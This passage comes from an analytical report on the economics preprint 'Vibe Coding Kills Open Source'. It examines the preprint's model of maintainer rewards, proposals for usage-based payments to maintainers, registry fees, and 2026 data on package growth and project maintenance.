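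Whitacre (2026), in *Fueling Open Source with Vibes & Money*, argued that open source is a way for a community to develop software, not a business model. Tailwind Labs ran a business next to an open-source project and used some of the proceeds to subsidise it. If that kind of business collapses, open source loses one source of subsidy. The title "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" would be true only if the business and the project were the same thing.

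He disclosed his stake in the subject. When he wrote the article, he worked for Sentry, a software company, and was directly involved in Open Source Pledge and Open Source Endowment, two funding schemes for maintainers that he asked readers to support. His interest in these schemes probably makes him readier to believe that gifts suit open source better than sales do. It doesn't explain his optimism, though, because a fundraiser would normally gain from agreeing that open source is dying. He also conceded that Tailwind had proved the economists right about attention-based businesses, and agreed with them that maintainers need new sources of money.

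Whitacre is right that a licence makes a program open source, whoever pays for the work. But his argument is a stronger objection to the paper's title than to its model, which depends only on people doing less of something when they get less for it. Wathan wrote that without customers the company couldn't afford to maintain the framework. It has to pay its engineers whether or not the customers' money is called a subsidy.

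Whitacre's other point, that open source is a gift community, is a bigger problem for the preprint. Many people publish a program because they needed it themselves or enjoy the work, and would do so even if nobody else used it. In the preprint's equations, a developer's whole return comes from users, so nobody would share a package that had no users.

The preprint's counts suggest that people do publish code without contact with users. Koren and colleagues count more than twice as many JavaScript packages on npm as projects that another project has ever depended on. Even if all those projects were on npm, more than half the published packages would have no known dependents. Some will have users in private code that the count misses, and some authors surely hoped for an audience that never came. The model rules out that disappointment because its developers know a program's quality before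 they share it. Some of these authors probably published for reasons other than attracting users.

Those authors may not matter much to anyone else. Users are not affected when a package nobody uses disappears, but they need years of dull maintenance on the packages they do use. Enjoyment better explains why someone writes a date library one weekend than why they still answer questions about it six years later.

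### A wider meaning of reward

Koren and colleagues reply to people who see no money in open source that they never meant only money. In their limitations section, they ask readers to interpret engagement broadly, to include being discovered as a developer and getting job opportunities. Koren made the same point to The Register. As PC Gamer reported it, he listed community recognition, reputation and job prospects among the things maintainers may lose.

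This answers the Hacker News readers well. A maintainer who makes no money from a package may still have got a job through it, as Learner did with his map of rivers. The answer also lets the model apply to far more of open source than it would if it covered only businesses like Tailwind's.

However, under the equation π = π̄(1−v), a maintainer loses the whole reward from a user who switches to an agent. This is plausible for sales from a template shop at the end of a documentation page, but much less so for reputation, which a maintainer can also build through talks, other maintainers and employers who look up who wrote the package. A recruiter who reads a maintainer's code is not one of the package's users, and nothing in the model explains why the recruiter would stop reading it when users switch to agents.

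The preprint's argument is therefore limited whichever way "reward" is defined. If it means sales through a website, the full loss is believable but applies to few projects. Including reputation extends the argument to a great many projects, but their loss is probably partial, and a partial loss can leave users better off even in the preprint's own model.

Reputation may be shrinking for another reason. One maintainer in the Hacker News thread no longer finds open-source work worthwhile, because people used to be impressed by the effort and now assume that AI did it. The maintainer says fewer people give stars or read the code. This is one person's account, but it describes a real loss of reward that would happen even if every user still came to the project directly. The damage here comes from developers using AI to write code, which is harmless to open source in the preprint's short-run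 case.

### How much must come from elsewhere

"Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" doesn't leave other income out. After the long-run theorem, the authors divide the reward into two parts. A share α (alpha) doesn't depend on how users reach the package, and they give enterprise licences and foundation grants as examples. The rest does depend on it, and an agent user brings in less of that part, according to the vibe discount ρ. The reward per user, compared with its level before AI, is then

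π/π₀ = 1 − (1−α)ρv

Setting α to 0 and ρ to 1 restores the traditional business model. "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" examines how far the reward could fall before fewer developers started projects than in a world without AI. The reward can fall somewhat before that happens because agents make software cheaper to build.

At v = 0.7 and the preferred parameter values, this saving alone would raise entry by 16 per cent. Because entry is so sensitive to the reward, a fall of roughly 11 per cent in the reward is enough to cancel the gain. The general condition, which the preprint calls the minimum monetization bound, is

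π/π₀ ≥ (1−v)^ω, where ω = (1/θ) / (1/β + 1/σ − 1/γ)

The preferred values give an ω of 0.1, and 0.3 to the power of 0.1 is about 0.89, so the reward can fall by at most about 11 per cent. If agent users bring in none of the usage-dependent part, the reward falls by 0.7 × (1−α), so α has to be at least 0.84. This is the basis for the claim that about 84 per cent of the reward must come from sources that don't depend on how people use the package.

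A project can also meet the condition if only part of its reward is independent. If half is independent, then for the other half agent users have to bring in about 68 per cent of what direct users bring in.

The 84 per cent refers only to the number of developers who start a project, not to a level below which open source fails. The table applies the preprint's equations to other values of α, assuming that v is 0.7 and agent users bring in nothing on the rest.

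| Share of reward independent of how users reach the package | Entry | Shared packages | User utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −74% | −70% | −36% |
| 20% | −58% | −56% | −15% |
| 50% | −32% | −35% | +14% |
| 84% | no change | −11% | +44% |
| All | +16% | no change | +57% |

At a share of 84 per cent, the supposed danger line, as many developers start projects as before, but they release 11 per cent fewer packages. Keeping the number of packages the same would take a share of 100 per cent, because in the model that number depends on the reward and not on the cost of building. Users are 44 per cent better off at the 84 per cent share, and they break even at only about 35 per cent. The 35 per cent figure is the relevant one for the more alarming half of the abstract, which concerns whether people are worse off.

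The 84 per cent also varies moderately with the parameters. With β at 2/3, the value the authors use as a check, the required share is 72 per cent. With θ at 4, it is 88 per cent. Higher adoption reduces it, from 88 per cent at v = 0.3 to 77 per cent at v = 0.9, because high adoption in the model implies that agents are very productive.

### What the real share might be

Comparing these thresholds with reality requires knowing α. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that companies and foundations provide a lot of money, but judge that in many parts of open source it is far below 84 per cent. A footnote cites their earlier discussion of how maintainers earn rewards, where the only figure on the sources of money is a market research firm's estimate that large enterprises accounted for more than 69 per cent of the open-source services market in 2022.

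That figure describes who bought services but doesn't show who received the money. A consultancy that installs a database for a bank may have written none of the database's code. The figure also covers only paid services, so it excludes job offers and reputation. A sale to a large enterprise may also depend on direct use, for example if an engineer reads the documentation and then persuades a manager to pay.

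If the 69 per cent did measure α, the welfare result in the preprint's abstract would not hold, because it requires a share below about 35 per cent. At a share of 69 per cent, entry would fall by 14 per cent and the number of packages by 22 per cent, but users would be about 31 per cent better off than before AI.

The preprint's other figure, from a 2024 survey, is that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly through their employees' working time. This can't be converted into a percentage of all maintainers' total reward because the preprint doesn't estimate that total, which would include the value of their reputations.

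According to ITPro's *The open source industry is booming as firms invest billions in ecosystem*, more than half of the direct funding in the survey went to contractors, 16 per cent went to foundations, and only 4 per cent went directly to maintainers. Contractors and foundations may also pay for maintenance, so the 4 per cent figure doesn't show how much maintenance the money buys.

The time that companies pay their employees to spend on open source is better evidence for the objectors. A programmer whose employer assigns them to a package gets the same salary whether its users read the documentation or leave everything to an agent. The second premise is therefore false for such a project, at least while the employer still needs the package.

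Even an accurate average could be misleading. Companies presumably assign employees to software they already depend on, so the independent money probably goes mostly to established projects. The average share could then be well above 84 per cent while a new package by an unknown developer gets no independent money. The preprint's model can't represent this, because all its developers earn the same reward per user. But this situation would best fit Koren's worry about projects that never find their first users.

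### What commercial companies report

More recent evidence comes from companies that build a business on open-source software. *The State of Commercial Open Source 2026* (Linux Foundation, 2026) surveyed 225 founders and enterprise leaders. In November the Linux Foundation announced that 72 per cent of them reported a net positive effect from AI and 8 per cent a negative one, according to Slashdot's *How Will AI Affect Open Source Development?* (2026), which quotes the announcement.

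This result would be very strange if AI were destroying the income of open-source companies in general. Tailwind's experience in January was evidently not typical of the companies that answered.

The reasons they gave are less damaging to the preprint. They named internal productivity most often (73 per cent), ahead of an expanding market (46 per cent) and new ways to earn money (39 per cent). The preprint already includes productivity gains, and its short-run case predicts that developers who use AI will do well as long as their users still come directly. A company can report a net benefit in 2026 and still lose customers later, once more of them let agents choose their software.

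The companies' sources of revenue give more support to the objectors. Support and services earned money for 63 per cent of companies, running the software for customers in the cloud did so for 49 per cent, and 43 per cent used open core, in which the basic program is free and extra features cost money. Most combined at least two of these. Cloud customers keep paying when an agent does the work, and may pay more if the agent uses the service heavily. Tailwind's sales were one-time, so they did not bring in this continuing revenue.

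These percentages count companies, so they don't give α either. A firm with a small support contract and a large cloud business counts once under each heading. The revenue also depends more on direct use than it may appear to. The Linux Foundation summarises the usual route to a sale as "Developers adopt, executives buy", and 57 per cent of respondents named brand recognition and trust as their main advantage over competitors. If developers stop noticing which database an agent has installed, it's unclear who will recommend the paid version to executives.

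Matthieu Lavergne, a partner at the venture capital firm Serena and one of the report's three authors, expects the opposite. Slashdot quotes him as saying that agents will become open source's largest users and will choose software that is "open, proven and trusted". That may well help established companies, but it would hurt new projects, which are not yet proven.

The Linux Foundation's *2026 COSS Survey* (2026) has other limits. All the answers are the respondents' own judgements, and programmers in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether AI had sped them up. The survey invited founders and leaders of commercial open-source companies to volunteer, and offered them a discount on training courses in return. Companies that had already closed couldn't take part, and people whose business was in trouble may have been less likely to respond.

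Lavergne, whose firm co-produced the study, predicts that founders who cater to agents will "define the infrastructure of the AI era". The sponsors include Amazon's cloud division and Red Hat, which both earn money from open-source software. These interests are a reason to discount the slogan that came with the figures, though they don't make the figures wrong, and the researchers have published the data so that others can check them. Chris Aniszczyk of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which also sponsored the study, said the findings prove that AI is no threat to commercial open source, but a survey of how founders feel this year can't prove that.

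The most serious gap is that the survey includes no unpaid maintainers. A founder with a cloud service and a sales team has already solved the problem the preprint describes. Someone who maintains a small package in the evenings, hoping it will lead to a better job, has no company or revenue to report on. The broad reading of the preprint depends on whether agents reduce that person's chances of getting such a job, and neither the survey nor Tailwind's accounts show this.

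## The proposal to pay maintainers by usage

If people who work through agents no longer bring maintainers any reward, someone else has to provide it, and Koren and colleagues want AI companies to do so. They call their scheme "Spotify for open source", after the streaming service that pays musicians out of subscribers' fees.

### How the payments would work

AI companies would record each time a coding agent loads a package, and auditors would check the records. Each company would set aside part of its subscription revenue and divide it among maintainers in proportion to how often agents used their packages. Koren and colleagues expect the data to be cheap to collect, because AI companies already count tokens, tool calls and package downloads. They don't suggest a percentage of revenue in their policy section.

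In the model, the payments reduce the vibe discount, ρ. If a maintainer's whole reward depends on use, the number of shared packages falls to 1 − ρv of its old level, where v is the share of users going through agents. Suppose AI companies pay a fifth of what a direct user brought in, so that ρ is 0.8. With 70 per cent of users going through agents, the fall in packages shrinks from 70 to 56 per cent. A payment of a fifth is far below the 84 per cent needed to keep entry at its old level, but if everyone used agents, a fifth of the packages would remain, whereas without payments none would.

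Unlike a grant, the pool would also grow as more people subscribed, so maintainers would get more money from AI companies just as they lost direct users.

Deciding what counts as use would be harder than collecting the data. An agent building something like the Financial Times app, which has more than 2,000 packages, might choose a few dozen that bring in the rest as dependencies. Paying only for the chosen packages would leave little-noticed infrastructure with nothing, while paying equally for every installed package would give a three-line utility as much as a database. Payment per load would also give people a reason to have agents load their own packages repeatedly. And if an agent wrote its own substitute for a package, the maintainer of the original would earn nothing.

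Koren and colleagues also suggest direct grants from foundations, companies and governments, and income that doesn't depend on engagement, such as enterprise licences.

In the preprint's model, money that adds to maintainers' reward for sharing increases the number of packages, while money that makes software cheaper to build attracts more developers and improves quality but adds no packages. The preprint gives foundation grants as an example of both kinds of funding.

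"Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" also says that "developer-side revenue" slows the decline but can't prevent a collapse if agent users bring in nothing. If this means income that doesn't depend on how people reach a package, the paper's own equation gives a less pessimistic result. When a fifth of the reward is independent, the number of packages never drops below a fifth of its old level.

### "Only for a fee"

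Under Koren and colleagues' main proposal, AI companies would pay and the code would stay free. Someone who downloads a package directly would owe nothing, and someone who uses an agent would contribute through their existing subscription, whose price might rise. Masiero's standfirst on heise wrongly says the study recommends that open-source software "should only be available for a fee".

A compulsory fee would hardly be compatible with open source, because the licence lets anyone who buys a copy give it away. In *Nobody pays for open source. We can force them to* (2026), Laurie Voss, who spent five years at npm, writes that when Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis each changed their licences to restrict commercial use, outsiders took the last open version and kept developing it. Elastic and Redis later went back to open-source licences.

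In his article, Masiero describes a paid model that distributes revenue to maintainers and contributors, but he doesn't mention that the AI companies would pay. Slashdot and Dataconomy correctly explained that they would, and Dataconomy also listed foundation, corporate and public funding.

The maintainers of Polly, a library that helps programs recover from temporary faults, introduced a fee in July. Hulen (2026) explains in *Introducing the Open Source Maintenance Fee for Polly* that a company pays $20 a month if it earns at least $20,000 from a product that uses the library. Individuals, students and smaller businesses pay nothing. The source code stays open, so anyone may still copy and change it.

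The fee is the same whether a company's programmers read Polly's documentation or leave everything to an agent, so it is the kind of independent income the preprint describes. A thousand paying companies would bring in $240,000 a year. But a company has to know that it uses Polly before it can pay, and an agent may have chosen the library without anyone noticing.

### What a small project would earn

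Hackaday called the comparison with Spotify "painfully apt" because about 80 per cent of artists there are rarely played and earn almost nothing. Whether maintainers would do better depends on how unevenly AI agents use packages.

If usage follows a Pareto distribution with exponent a, the top fraction p of packages receives p^(1−1/a) of the money. This report calculated the table's figures from two of the preprint's slopes for GitHub stars, using stars as a stand-in for usage. The slope is about 2 for the most popular projects and 1.08 for the full sample. The last column assumes a pool of $100 million a year for the 392,828 JavaScript projects that other projects depend on, an average of about $255 each.

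| Exponent | Share of the top 1% | Share of the bottom 80% | Yearly payment to the median project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 55% | $180 |
| 1.08 | 71% | 11% | $36 |

Hackaday's objection is mostly right if the exponent is 1.08, but it fails if the exponent is 2, because the bottom 80 per cent would then receive more than half the money.

The lower concentration is more believable for stars, because the exponent of 1.08 fits badly among the top projects, which determine the top 1 per cent's share. But use is probably more concentrated than stars are, because people star projects they notice, and a package buried deep in other packages can be used almost everywhere yet have few stars. *Nobody pays for open source. We can force them to* cites a Harvard estimate that 5 per cent of developers produce 96 per cent of open source's value to companies. A Pareto distribution that unequal has an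 exponent of about 1.01. The top 1 per cent would then get 94 per cent of the money and the bottom 80 per cent about 2 per cent, much as Hackaday describes.

None of these figures includes packages that nobody uses, which would get nothing under any scheme that pays for use.

The old reward was just as unequal, at least in the preprint's model, where a maintainer's return was already proportional to the number of users. Payments that fully replaced the lost reward would restore the old distribution, in which many maintainers got very little. Hackaday's objection therefore applies to open source before AI as much as to the proposal.

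It is stronger outside the model, because the benefits of reputation don't come in small, equal amounts. A few hundred users might lead to one job offer like Learner's, and $36 a year wouldn't replace that. The maintainers Koren worries about most, those with new or marginally successful projects, would gain the least from usage payments.

Maintainers already earn little, however. Slashdot's *Is It Time For Open Source to Start Charging For Access?* quotes an opinion article in The Register in which Steven J. Vaughan-Nichols cites a 2024 survey. In that survey, 60 per cent of maintainers were unpaid, and only 26 per cent of the paid ones earned more than $1,000 a year.

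### Would agents pay only the famous packages?

Hackaday also predicts that the money would go only to packages that are common in the models' training data. The best test of this so far is *Generative AI and Market Structure in Open-Source Software* (Batikas, 2026). Copilot, which fully supported Python but not R, became available to many more people in October 2021. Batikas followed 1,351 packages available in both languages to see whether Python projects' choices changed relative to those of R projects.

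Dependencies became more concentrated, as if about 28 out of 961 packages had disappeared. The quarter of packages that other projects already depended on most gained new dependents, while the other three quarters showed no significant change. Models like Copilot's suggested packages from that top quarter 2.33 times as often as other packages. Hackaday seems to be right that models favour established packages but wrong about the reason, because how often a package appeared in the training data didn't predict its gains.

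A loss of 28 packages out of 961 is about 3 per cent, far less than if only the most prevalent packages were used. Batikas regards it as a lower bound because Copilot completed lines of code and left a person to decide whether to add a dependency, while an agent can add one directly. That is plausible, but the data don't test it.

Batikas's results also show that the measure of use would strongly affect which maintainers benefited. Downloads rose by 29 per cent for packages in the second-highest quarter and by about 9 per cent for those in the top quarter, so paying per download would have raised incomes fastest for maintainers of moderately established packages. Paying for each new project that depended on a package would have helped only those at the top.

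### Whitacre's reply

Koren and colleagues conclude that the infrastructure for such payments largely exists, and that "what is needed is coordination and will". Whitacre agrees, but warns that coordination and will are "quite costly". A couple of years earlier, he had proposed that cloud companies add a line for open source to their customers' invoices, and discussing the idea with a couple of likely companies convinced him of the difficulty.

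An AI company that joined the scheme alone would pay for packages its competitors could use free. Each company therefore has a reason to wait for the others, and the preprint offers no way to make them join at the same time.

Whitacre sees three ways to fund open source. A business can subsidise a project from its sales, as Tailwind Labs did. Companies can give voluntarily, under social pressure from schemes such as Open Source Pledge. Governments can use tax money, and his best example of this is Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund. He counts his invoice idea among the voluntary schemes, though he thinks it would feel more like a tax than the others. He also quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who doubts that people would ever accept any voluntary amount as enough.

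### What companies paid for in 2026

AI companies did give money. In March, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division and others. The money goes to security work, including help for maintainers who receive more automated reports of flaws than they can handle. In the preprint's terms, the grants lower the cost of upkeep but don't replace the reward lost when users switch to agents. They amount to less than 0.2 per cent of the $7.7 billion a year in the survey the preprint cites. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel developer quoted in the announcement, said that grant funding alone wouldn't solve the problem AI tools are causing for security teams.

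Miricioiu (2026) reports in *We just gave a million dollars to Open Source maintainers* that Sentry, Whitacre's former employer, raised its yearly open source budget from $750,000 to $1 million. Sentry divides the money among maintainers and foundations.

The closest thing to the preprint's proposal is at Open VSX, a registry of extensions for code editors, including the AI editors Cursor and Google's Antigravity. In April its operator, the Eclipse Foundation, began charging companies, but not individual developers or open-source projects, by the number of requests per second their products send. *Eclipse Foundation Launches Open VSX Managed Registry* (Loungou, 2026) reports that the first customers were Amazon's cloud division, Google and Cursor.

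Mike Milinkovich, the foundation's executive director, explained the decision in June on the podcast Open Source Security (2026). Open VSX took five years to reach 50 million downloads a month, then grew to 600 million in about a year and a half as AI editors adopted it. Most of the added cost was for security staff, not bandwidth. The team had grown from one person to eight within a year. The foundation charges companies that send more than three requests a second, and fewer than about 20 organisations account for most of the use.

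Open VSX therefore shows that AI companies will pay by usage, and that usage can be measured. But they are paying for a service: a promise that the registry will be available 99.95 per cent of the time, which became valuable to them after an outage in July 2025. A package maintainer has no such bargaining power, because the licence lets the companies keep using the code without paying. The fees go towards running Open VSX, and the people who write the extensions don't get a share.

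Other registries want to follow. In May, *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* (2026), from the Linux Foundation's Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), announced a working group through which the registries would develop ways to charge commercial users while keeping access free for individuals. In September, large technology companies committed to sustainable funding for public registries, according to OpenSSF's *Sustainable Package Registries* (2026). Woollacott's *Firms pledge increased financial support for public package registries* (2026) reported OpenSSF's view that existing funding was inadequate because infrastructure and security costs were rising.

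Voss wants registries to go further by charging companies and automatically passing part of the money to maintainers. Voss argues that voluntary schemes have failed for 30 years because asking for money doesn't scale. A registry already has customers to bill and can limit those who don't pay, so the plan avoids much of the coordination that Whitacre found costly. It would also cover companies whose programmers don't use AI.

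OpenSSF expects registries to serve more than 10 trillion downloads in 2026, so a charge of one cent per thousand downloads would raise about $100 million if companies paid it on all of them. Registries would need some of that for their own security and running costs before maintainers received anything. Companies would also have a reason to keep their own copies and download less.

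## What "kills" would mean, and what happened in 2026

A maintainer can lose interest in a project long before anyone would call it dead, and open source could shrink a good deal without collapsing. Between them, the preprint and the press made five different claims, from weakest to strongest:

- Maintainers of small projects lose motivation.
- Developers share fewer packages.
- Users end up worse off, even after counting what AI does for them.
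- Open source collapses as AI use becomes universal.
- Open source is dying now.

The table matches the best-known wording to these claims.

| Wording | Closest claim | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Koren to The Register: "High-quality projects can still thrive" | Maintainers of small projects lose motivation | A worry about new and marginal projects |
| Preprint's abstract | Developers share fewer packages and users end up worse off | Only if maintainers' rewards all come from direct engagement |
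| Preprint's conclusion | Open source collapses as AI use becomes universal | The same condition |
| Preprint's title | Open source is dying, or bound to die | None |
| PC Gamer's headline | The same as the title | Quotation marks and the word "claims" |
| heise's headline | Developers share fewer packages, by implication | "Endangers" |
| Tech Newsday's headline | Developers share fewer packages | "Could weaken" |
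| 404 Media's headline | Open source is dying now | "Researchers argue" |
| Hackaday's headline | Open source is dying now | None |

"Kills" can describe a general tendency, as in "smoking kills", and an economist might read the title that way. 404 Media and Hackaday changed it to "is killing", which can only describe something already happening. Hackaday opened its article more cautiously, asking whether vibe coding risks "destroying the Open Source ecosystem".

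Koren and colleagues come closest to these headlines in their conclusion, where they write that "collapse is inevitable as adoption approaches universality" if agent users bring maintainers nothing. They later describe the paper "not as a doom prophecy but as a call to action". The two statements are compatible because the authors want to change how maintainers are paid.

### Fewer packages, better-off users

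The five claims do not necessarily follow from one another, although they appear to. In the preprint's own model, developers can share far fewer packages while users end up better off.

Suppose that 70 per cent of users go through agents and that each of them brings a maintainer half of what a direct user does, a vibe discount of 0.5. The average reward per user falls to 1 − 0.5 × 0.7, or 65 per cent of its old level, and the number of shared packages falls with it, by 35 per cent. With the preprint's standard values, entry changes by a factor of

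0.65^1.25 × 1.49^0.375 ≈ 0.68

where 1.49 is how much more useful agents make each package. So 32 per cent fewer developers start projects.

Agents multiply user utility by 1.49, the narrower choice of packages by 0.75, and a slight rise in average quality by 1.01. Together they multiply it by about 1.14, so users are about 14 per cent better off even though they have about a third fewer packages to choose from.

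The gain to users is sensitive to θ, the ease of switching between direct use and agents. It shrinks to about 2 per cent if θ is 4 instead of 3.

The claim of collapse is even more sensitive to how much reward agent users bring in. In the model, adoption approaches 100 per cent only as agents become enormously better than direct use. With θ at 3, 99 per cent adoption requires agents to be about 4.6 times as productive as direct use. At that level, if agent users bring in nothing, the number of packages falls by 99 per cent and users are 82 per cent worse off than before AI. If they bring in half the old reward, the number of packages falls by about half and users are more than three times as well off as before AI.

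The discount doesn't have to reach 1 for open source to collapse in the ordinary sense. At 0.95, only a twentieth of packages would survive universal adoption. But the discount is far lower for some projects. Bleasel notes that AI tools create more than 60 per cent of new databases at Supabase, which offers a hosted version of its open-source software. An agent that sets up a hosted database can bring Supabase a paying customer. The maintainer of a small library has nothing to host, so can't earn money this way.

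### OpenClaw

In February, Whitacre argued that vibe coding accelerates open source, and offered OpenClaw as a counterexample to the title. Peter Steinberger had vibe-coded OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and within three months it was the 14th most popular project on GitHub and had just overtaken the official copy of Linux in stars. Steinberger was putting it into a foundation instead of commercialising it, and enthusiasts were organising scores of meetups.

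Koren replies that a few star projects like these are weak evidence of how the rest are doing. He is right, since the preprint's model also allows individual projects to do very well while the total falls. OpenClaw shows that people can build a popular open-source project with AI, which Koren and colleagues never denied.

OpenClaw is also a poor test of the preprint's mechanism. Its fans know it by name and go to meetups about it, so its maintainers get plenty of attention. AI helped build the software, but users still deal with the project directly. This is the preprint's short-run case, in which AI helps open source. A stronger counterexample would be a new library that agents installed for people who had never heard of it, and whose maintainer still got paid or hired because of it.

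The project did draw in other developers. *After the Party* (2026) found that public listings of OpenClaw's "skills", add-ons that teach the agent new tasks, nearly doubled from 33,399 in March to 65,175 in June. Half of the skills had at most 515 downloads each, while the most-downloaded tenth had 47 per cent of all downloads. Rapid growth around one popular project can therefore leave most contributors with a small audience.

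A more recent example is the Craft suite, a set of open-source alternatives to programs such as Photoshop and Word. *The Customer Is the Builder* reports that its developers created 12 applications between 30 September and 7 October and credited AI in at least 61 per cent of the commits. By 12 October, 2,075 outsiders had filed issues and 876 had proposed changes. So software written largely by AI can attract much direct engagement. But according to the suite's own roadmaps, the typical application is only half ready for real work. Like OpenClaw, these are also programs that people choose for themselves.

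### New packages and repositories

If the long-run result already described the world, fewer people would be starting projects. The raw counts show the opposite.

*The Customer Is the Builder* tracks new packages on the main registries for four programming languages. On PyPI, the registry for Python, the number of new packages a month grew by an average of 26 per cent a year before ChatGPT and by 1 per cent a year between December 2022 and January 2025. After the first preview of Claude Code in February 2025, growth recovered to 23 per cent. On crates.io, the registry for Rust, the rates for the same three periods were 39, 19 and 123 per cent. Growth also sped up on the registries for Ruby and PHP. Similarly, Socket reported that AI is more than doubling the number of new JavaScript packages on npm each month.

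The timing doesn't fit the preprint's argument well. Growth slowed while people were mostly using chatbots and picked up when they began using agents, which are more likely to keep users from dealing with packages directly. But PyPI's growth since February 2025 has only returned to roughly its old pace, so the "explosion" of new software is much clearer in Rust than in Python.

The surge in new Python packages came later. *So where are all the AI apps?* (Gallagher and Dimmendaal, 2026), published on 12 March, found no obvious rise in new PyPI packages since ChatGPT, apart from a few spikes caused by spam and malware. Gallagher and Dimmendaal had to update it in April because developers had created more than 25,000 packages in March, nearly double the number a year earlier.

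GitHub has grown too. *The Customer Is the Builder* puts the increase in new public repositories at 67 per cent over twelve months. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026) reports record numbers of commits and pushes (uploads of commits to the site). More than 40 per cent of pull requests in September began with an agent's draft, up from 17 per cent in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). These figures cover the whole platform, not only open source. A narrower measure, in GitHub's *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update*, is the number of pushes and pull requests that developers sent to public repositories in other countries, which rose by 16 per cent in a single quarter.

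### Why the counts don't settle it

When a package took weeks to write, publishing it at least suggested that someone cared about it. An agent can now write and publish one in an afternoon, and the person who asked for it may never look at it again. *PyPI packages are increasing rapidly* (2026), by a programmer who scans new uploads for malware, reports that many recent ones are purely vibe-coded. The weekly number of new versions had risen by 30 per cent since 2025.

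A package count can also include packages that don't meet the preprint's standard for sharing. In its model, a package is worth sharing only if it has at least τ/π users, the cost of sharing divided by the reward per user. If the reward falls to 30 per cent of its old level, that minimum more than triples. A registry could gain many packages that nobody uses while the number that meet the minimum falls.

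Unused packages were common before AI agents. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, studied 2.44 million contributions to repositories that publish packages. They measured each contribution's impact by counting the other packages that came to depend on the repository's packages, directly or through one intermediary. Even after five years, 63 per cent of the contributions had no such dependents.

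*The Customer Is the Builder* tries to screen out throwaway packages. It counts a new PyPI project only if it has a second release within 90 days, and a Rust package only if it has more than one version. Screening hardly changes the acceleration on PyPI or crates.io, but it reduces the acceleration on the Ruby registry by more than a quarter. One-off uploads therefore don't account for all of the surge. Still, an agent can easily produce a second version the next day, and a package that survives its first three months may be abandoned in its second year.

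The 67 per cent rise in repositories may overstate the growth, because the search behind it finds only repositories that still exist, and people have had longer to delete last year's projects.

Many of the new packages are also tools for AI. piwheels' *PyPI stats 2026* (2026) finds that "mcp", the name of a protocol for connecting AI models to other software, is the third most common word in PyPI package names, with 13,420 appearances, ahead of "python". A boom in one field can raise the total even if developers in other fields are publishing less.

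The figures fit the preprint's short-run case better than its long-run one, since many more people are starting projects. They are strong evidence that developers are not giving up on publishing code, but much weaker evidence about whether users will have more good packages in five years.

### Maintenance and abandoned projects

A fall in the number of working maintainers would be better evidence of decline than a slowdown in new packages, but there is much less data on it. Gallagher and Dimmendaal took the 15,000 PyPI packages with the most downloads in December 2025, grouped them by the year they first appeared, and counted each group's releases as it aged. Developers release new versions of a package less often as it gets older, and this pattern hasn't changed since ChatGPT came out. Maintainers of popular packages don't seem to be giving up faster than before, and AI doesn't seem to be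 helping them release more often.

Gallagher and Dimmendaal's sample can't show how many projects have died, because it includes only packages that were popular at the end of 2025. Popular packages about AI had a median of 21 to 26 releases in their first year, while other popular packages stayed at about 10. They can't tell whether this is because people who build AI tools are better at using AI or because they have more funding.

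There are clearer signs of strain at established projects. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) finds that, across 294 widely used projects, pull requests rose after 2025 while the share that maintainers accepted and the issue resolution rate fell. The effect was strongest for people who contributed only once. Projects that respond by closing programmes for beginners may later run short of maintainers, since they recruit maintainers through those programmes. This strain comes from unwanted contact, whereas the preprint models the effects of maintainers losing contact with users.

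Newer projects may also depend on fewer people. *The Customer Is the Builder* found, in a small sample of open-source alternatives to commercial products, that those started since coding agents arrived have a median of 4 contributors, compared with 167 for those that predate ChatGPT. Older projects have had years longer to recruit, so much of the gap would exist without AI.

Counting active maintainers has become harder. On 8 October 2025, GitHub removed commit authors' names from its public activity stream, which researchers had used to follow millions of contributors. Researchers can still read the histories of individual repositories, but counting contributors across the whole site is no longer practical. Ibrahim and Zaki's data therefore stop in September 2025. Up to then, they found no detectable change after ChatGPT's release in how much of a contributor's success came from a lasting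 personal advantage. This finding is about who succeeds, so it would hold even if everyone became less successful.

The best evidence for loss of motivation is still personal testimony. A programmer with almost 30 years in open source writes on jmmv.dev that using AI agents takes away the pride of craftsmanship, and with it the desire to publish code. The programmer also worries that strangers will use agents to copy a project, add features quickly and draw away its community. Neither complaint is about users who no longer read the documentation. Agents had the opposite effect on Balter, making him willing to look after a neglected plugin again. Both effects are plausible, and a few blog posts can't show which is more common.

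Demand, at least, hasn't fallen. Open Source Initiative's *The 2026 State of Open Source Report* finds that fewer than 2 per cent of organisations reduced their use of open source in the past year. This is consistent with the preprint, which predicts trouble for maintainers even while people keep using their software.

### Closing the source

In April, Cal.com, an open-source alternative to the scheduling service Calendly, closed its source code. Bleasel reports that the company argued that, because AI tools can find security flaws, keeping code open is "like giving attackers the blueprints to the vault". It left a smaller version available under a free licence, without team features, automated workflows or single sign-on.

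A few days later Discourse, which makes open-source forum software, rejected this reasoning and kept its code open. Bleasel agrees with Discourse, because he thinks trust in open code comes from the people who read it. He also points out that products like Cal.com, marketed as cheaper, open alternatives, are most at risk from rivals who rebuild them with AI. That gives their makers a commercial reason to hide the code, whether or not it was Cal.com's reason.

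Cal.com's decision to close its code is a loss to open source, and the company blamed AI, but the case doesn't support the preprint's argument. Cal.com thought outsiders could learn too much from the code, a danger that would exist even if every user came directly to its website. It didn't say that users had stopped visiting the site or that agents had cut off its income.

Companies also appear to close their code less often than they open it up. In the Linux Foundation's survey of commercial open-source companies, nearly twice as many had opened up their core product in response to AI as had closed it. The survey could easily undercount closures, because a company that has closed its code may no longer consider itself an open-source company and so may not answer. Even so, Cal.com's decision doesn't show that companies in general are abandoning open source.

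Other companies spent money on open-source teams. Anthropic bought Bun, whose creator said it made no revenue, and OpenAI announced a deal for Astral, which makes popular Python tools. Bleasel notes that either buyer could have copied the code for free, so they were paying for the people. A reputation in open source can therefore still bring a maintainer a large reward, though very few will get such an offer.

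### What would count as evidence

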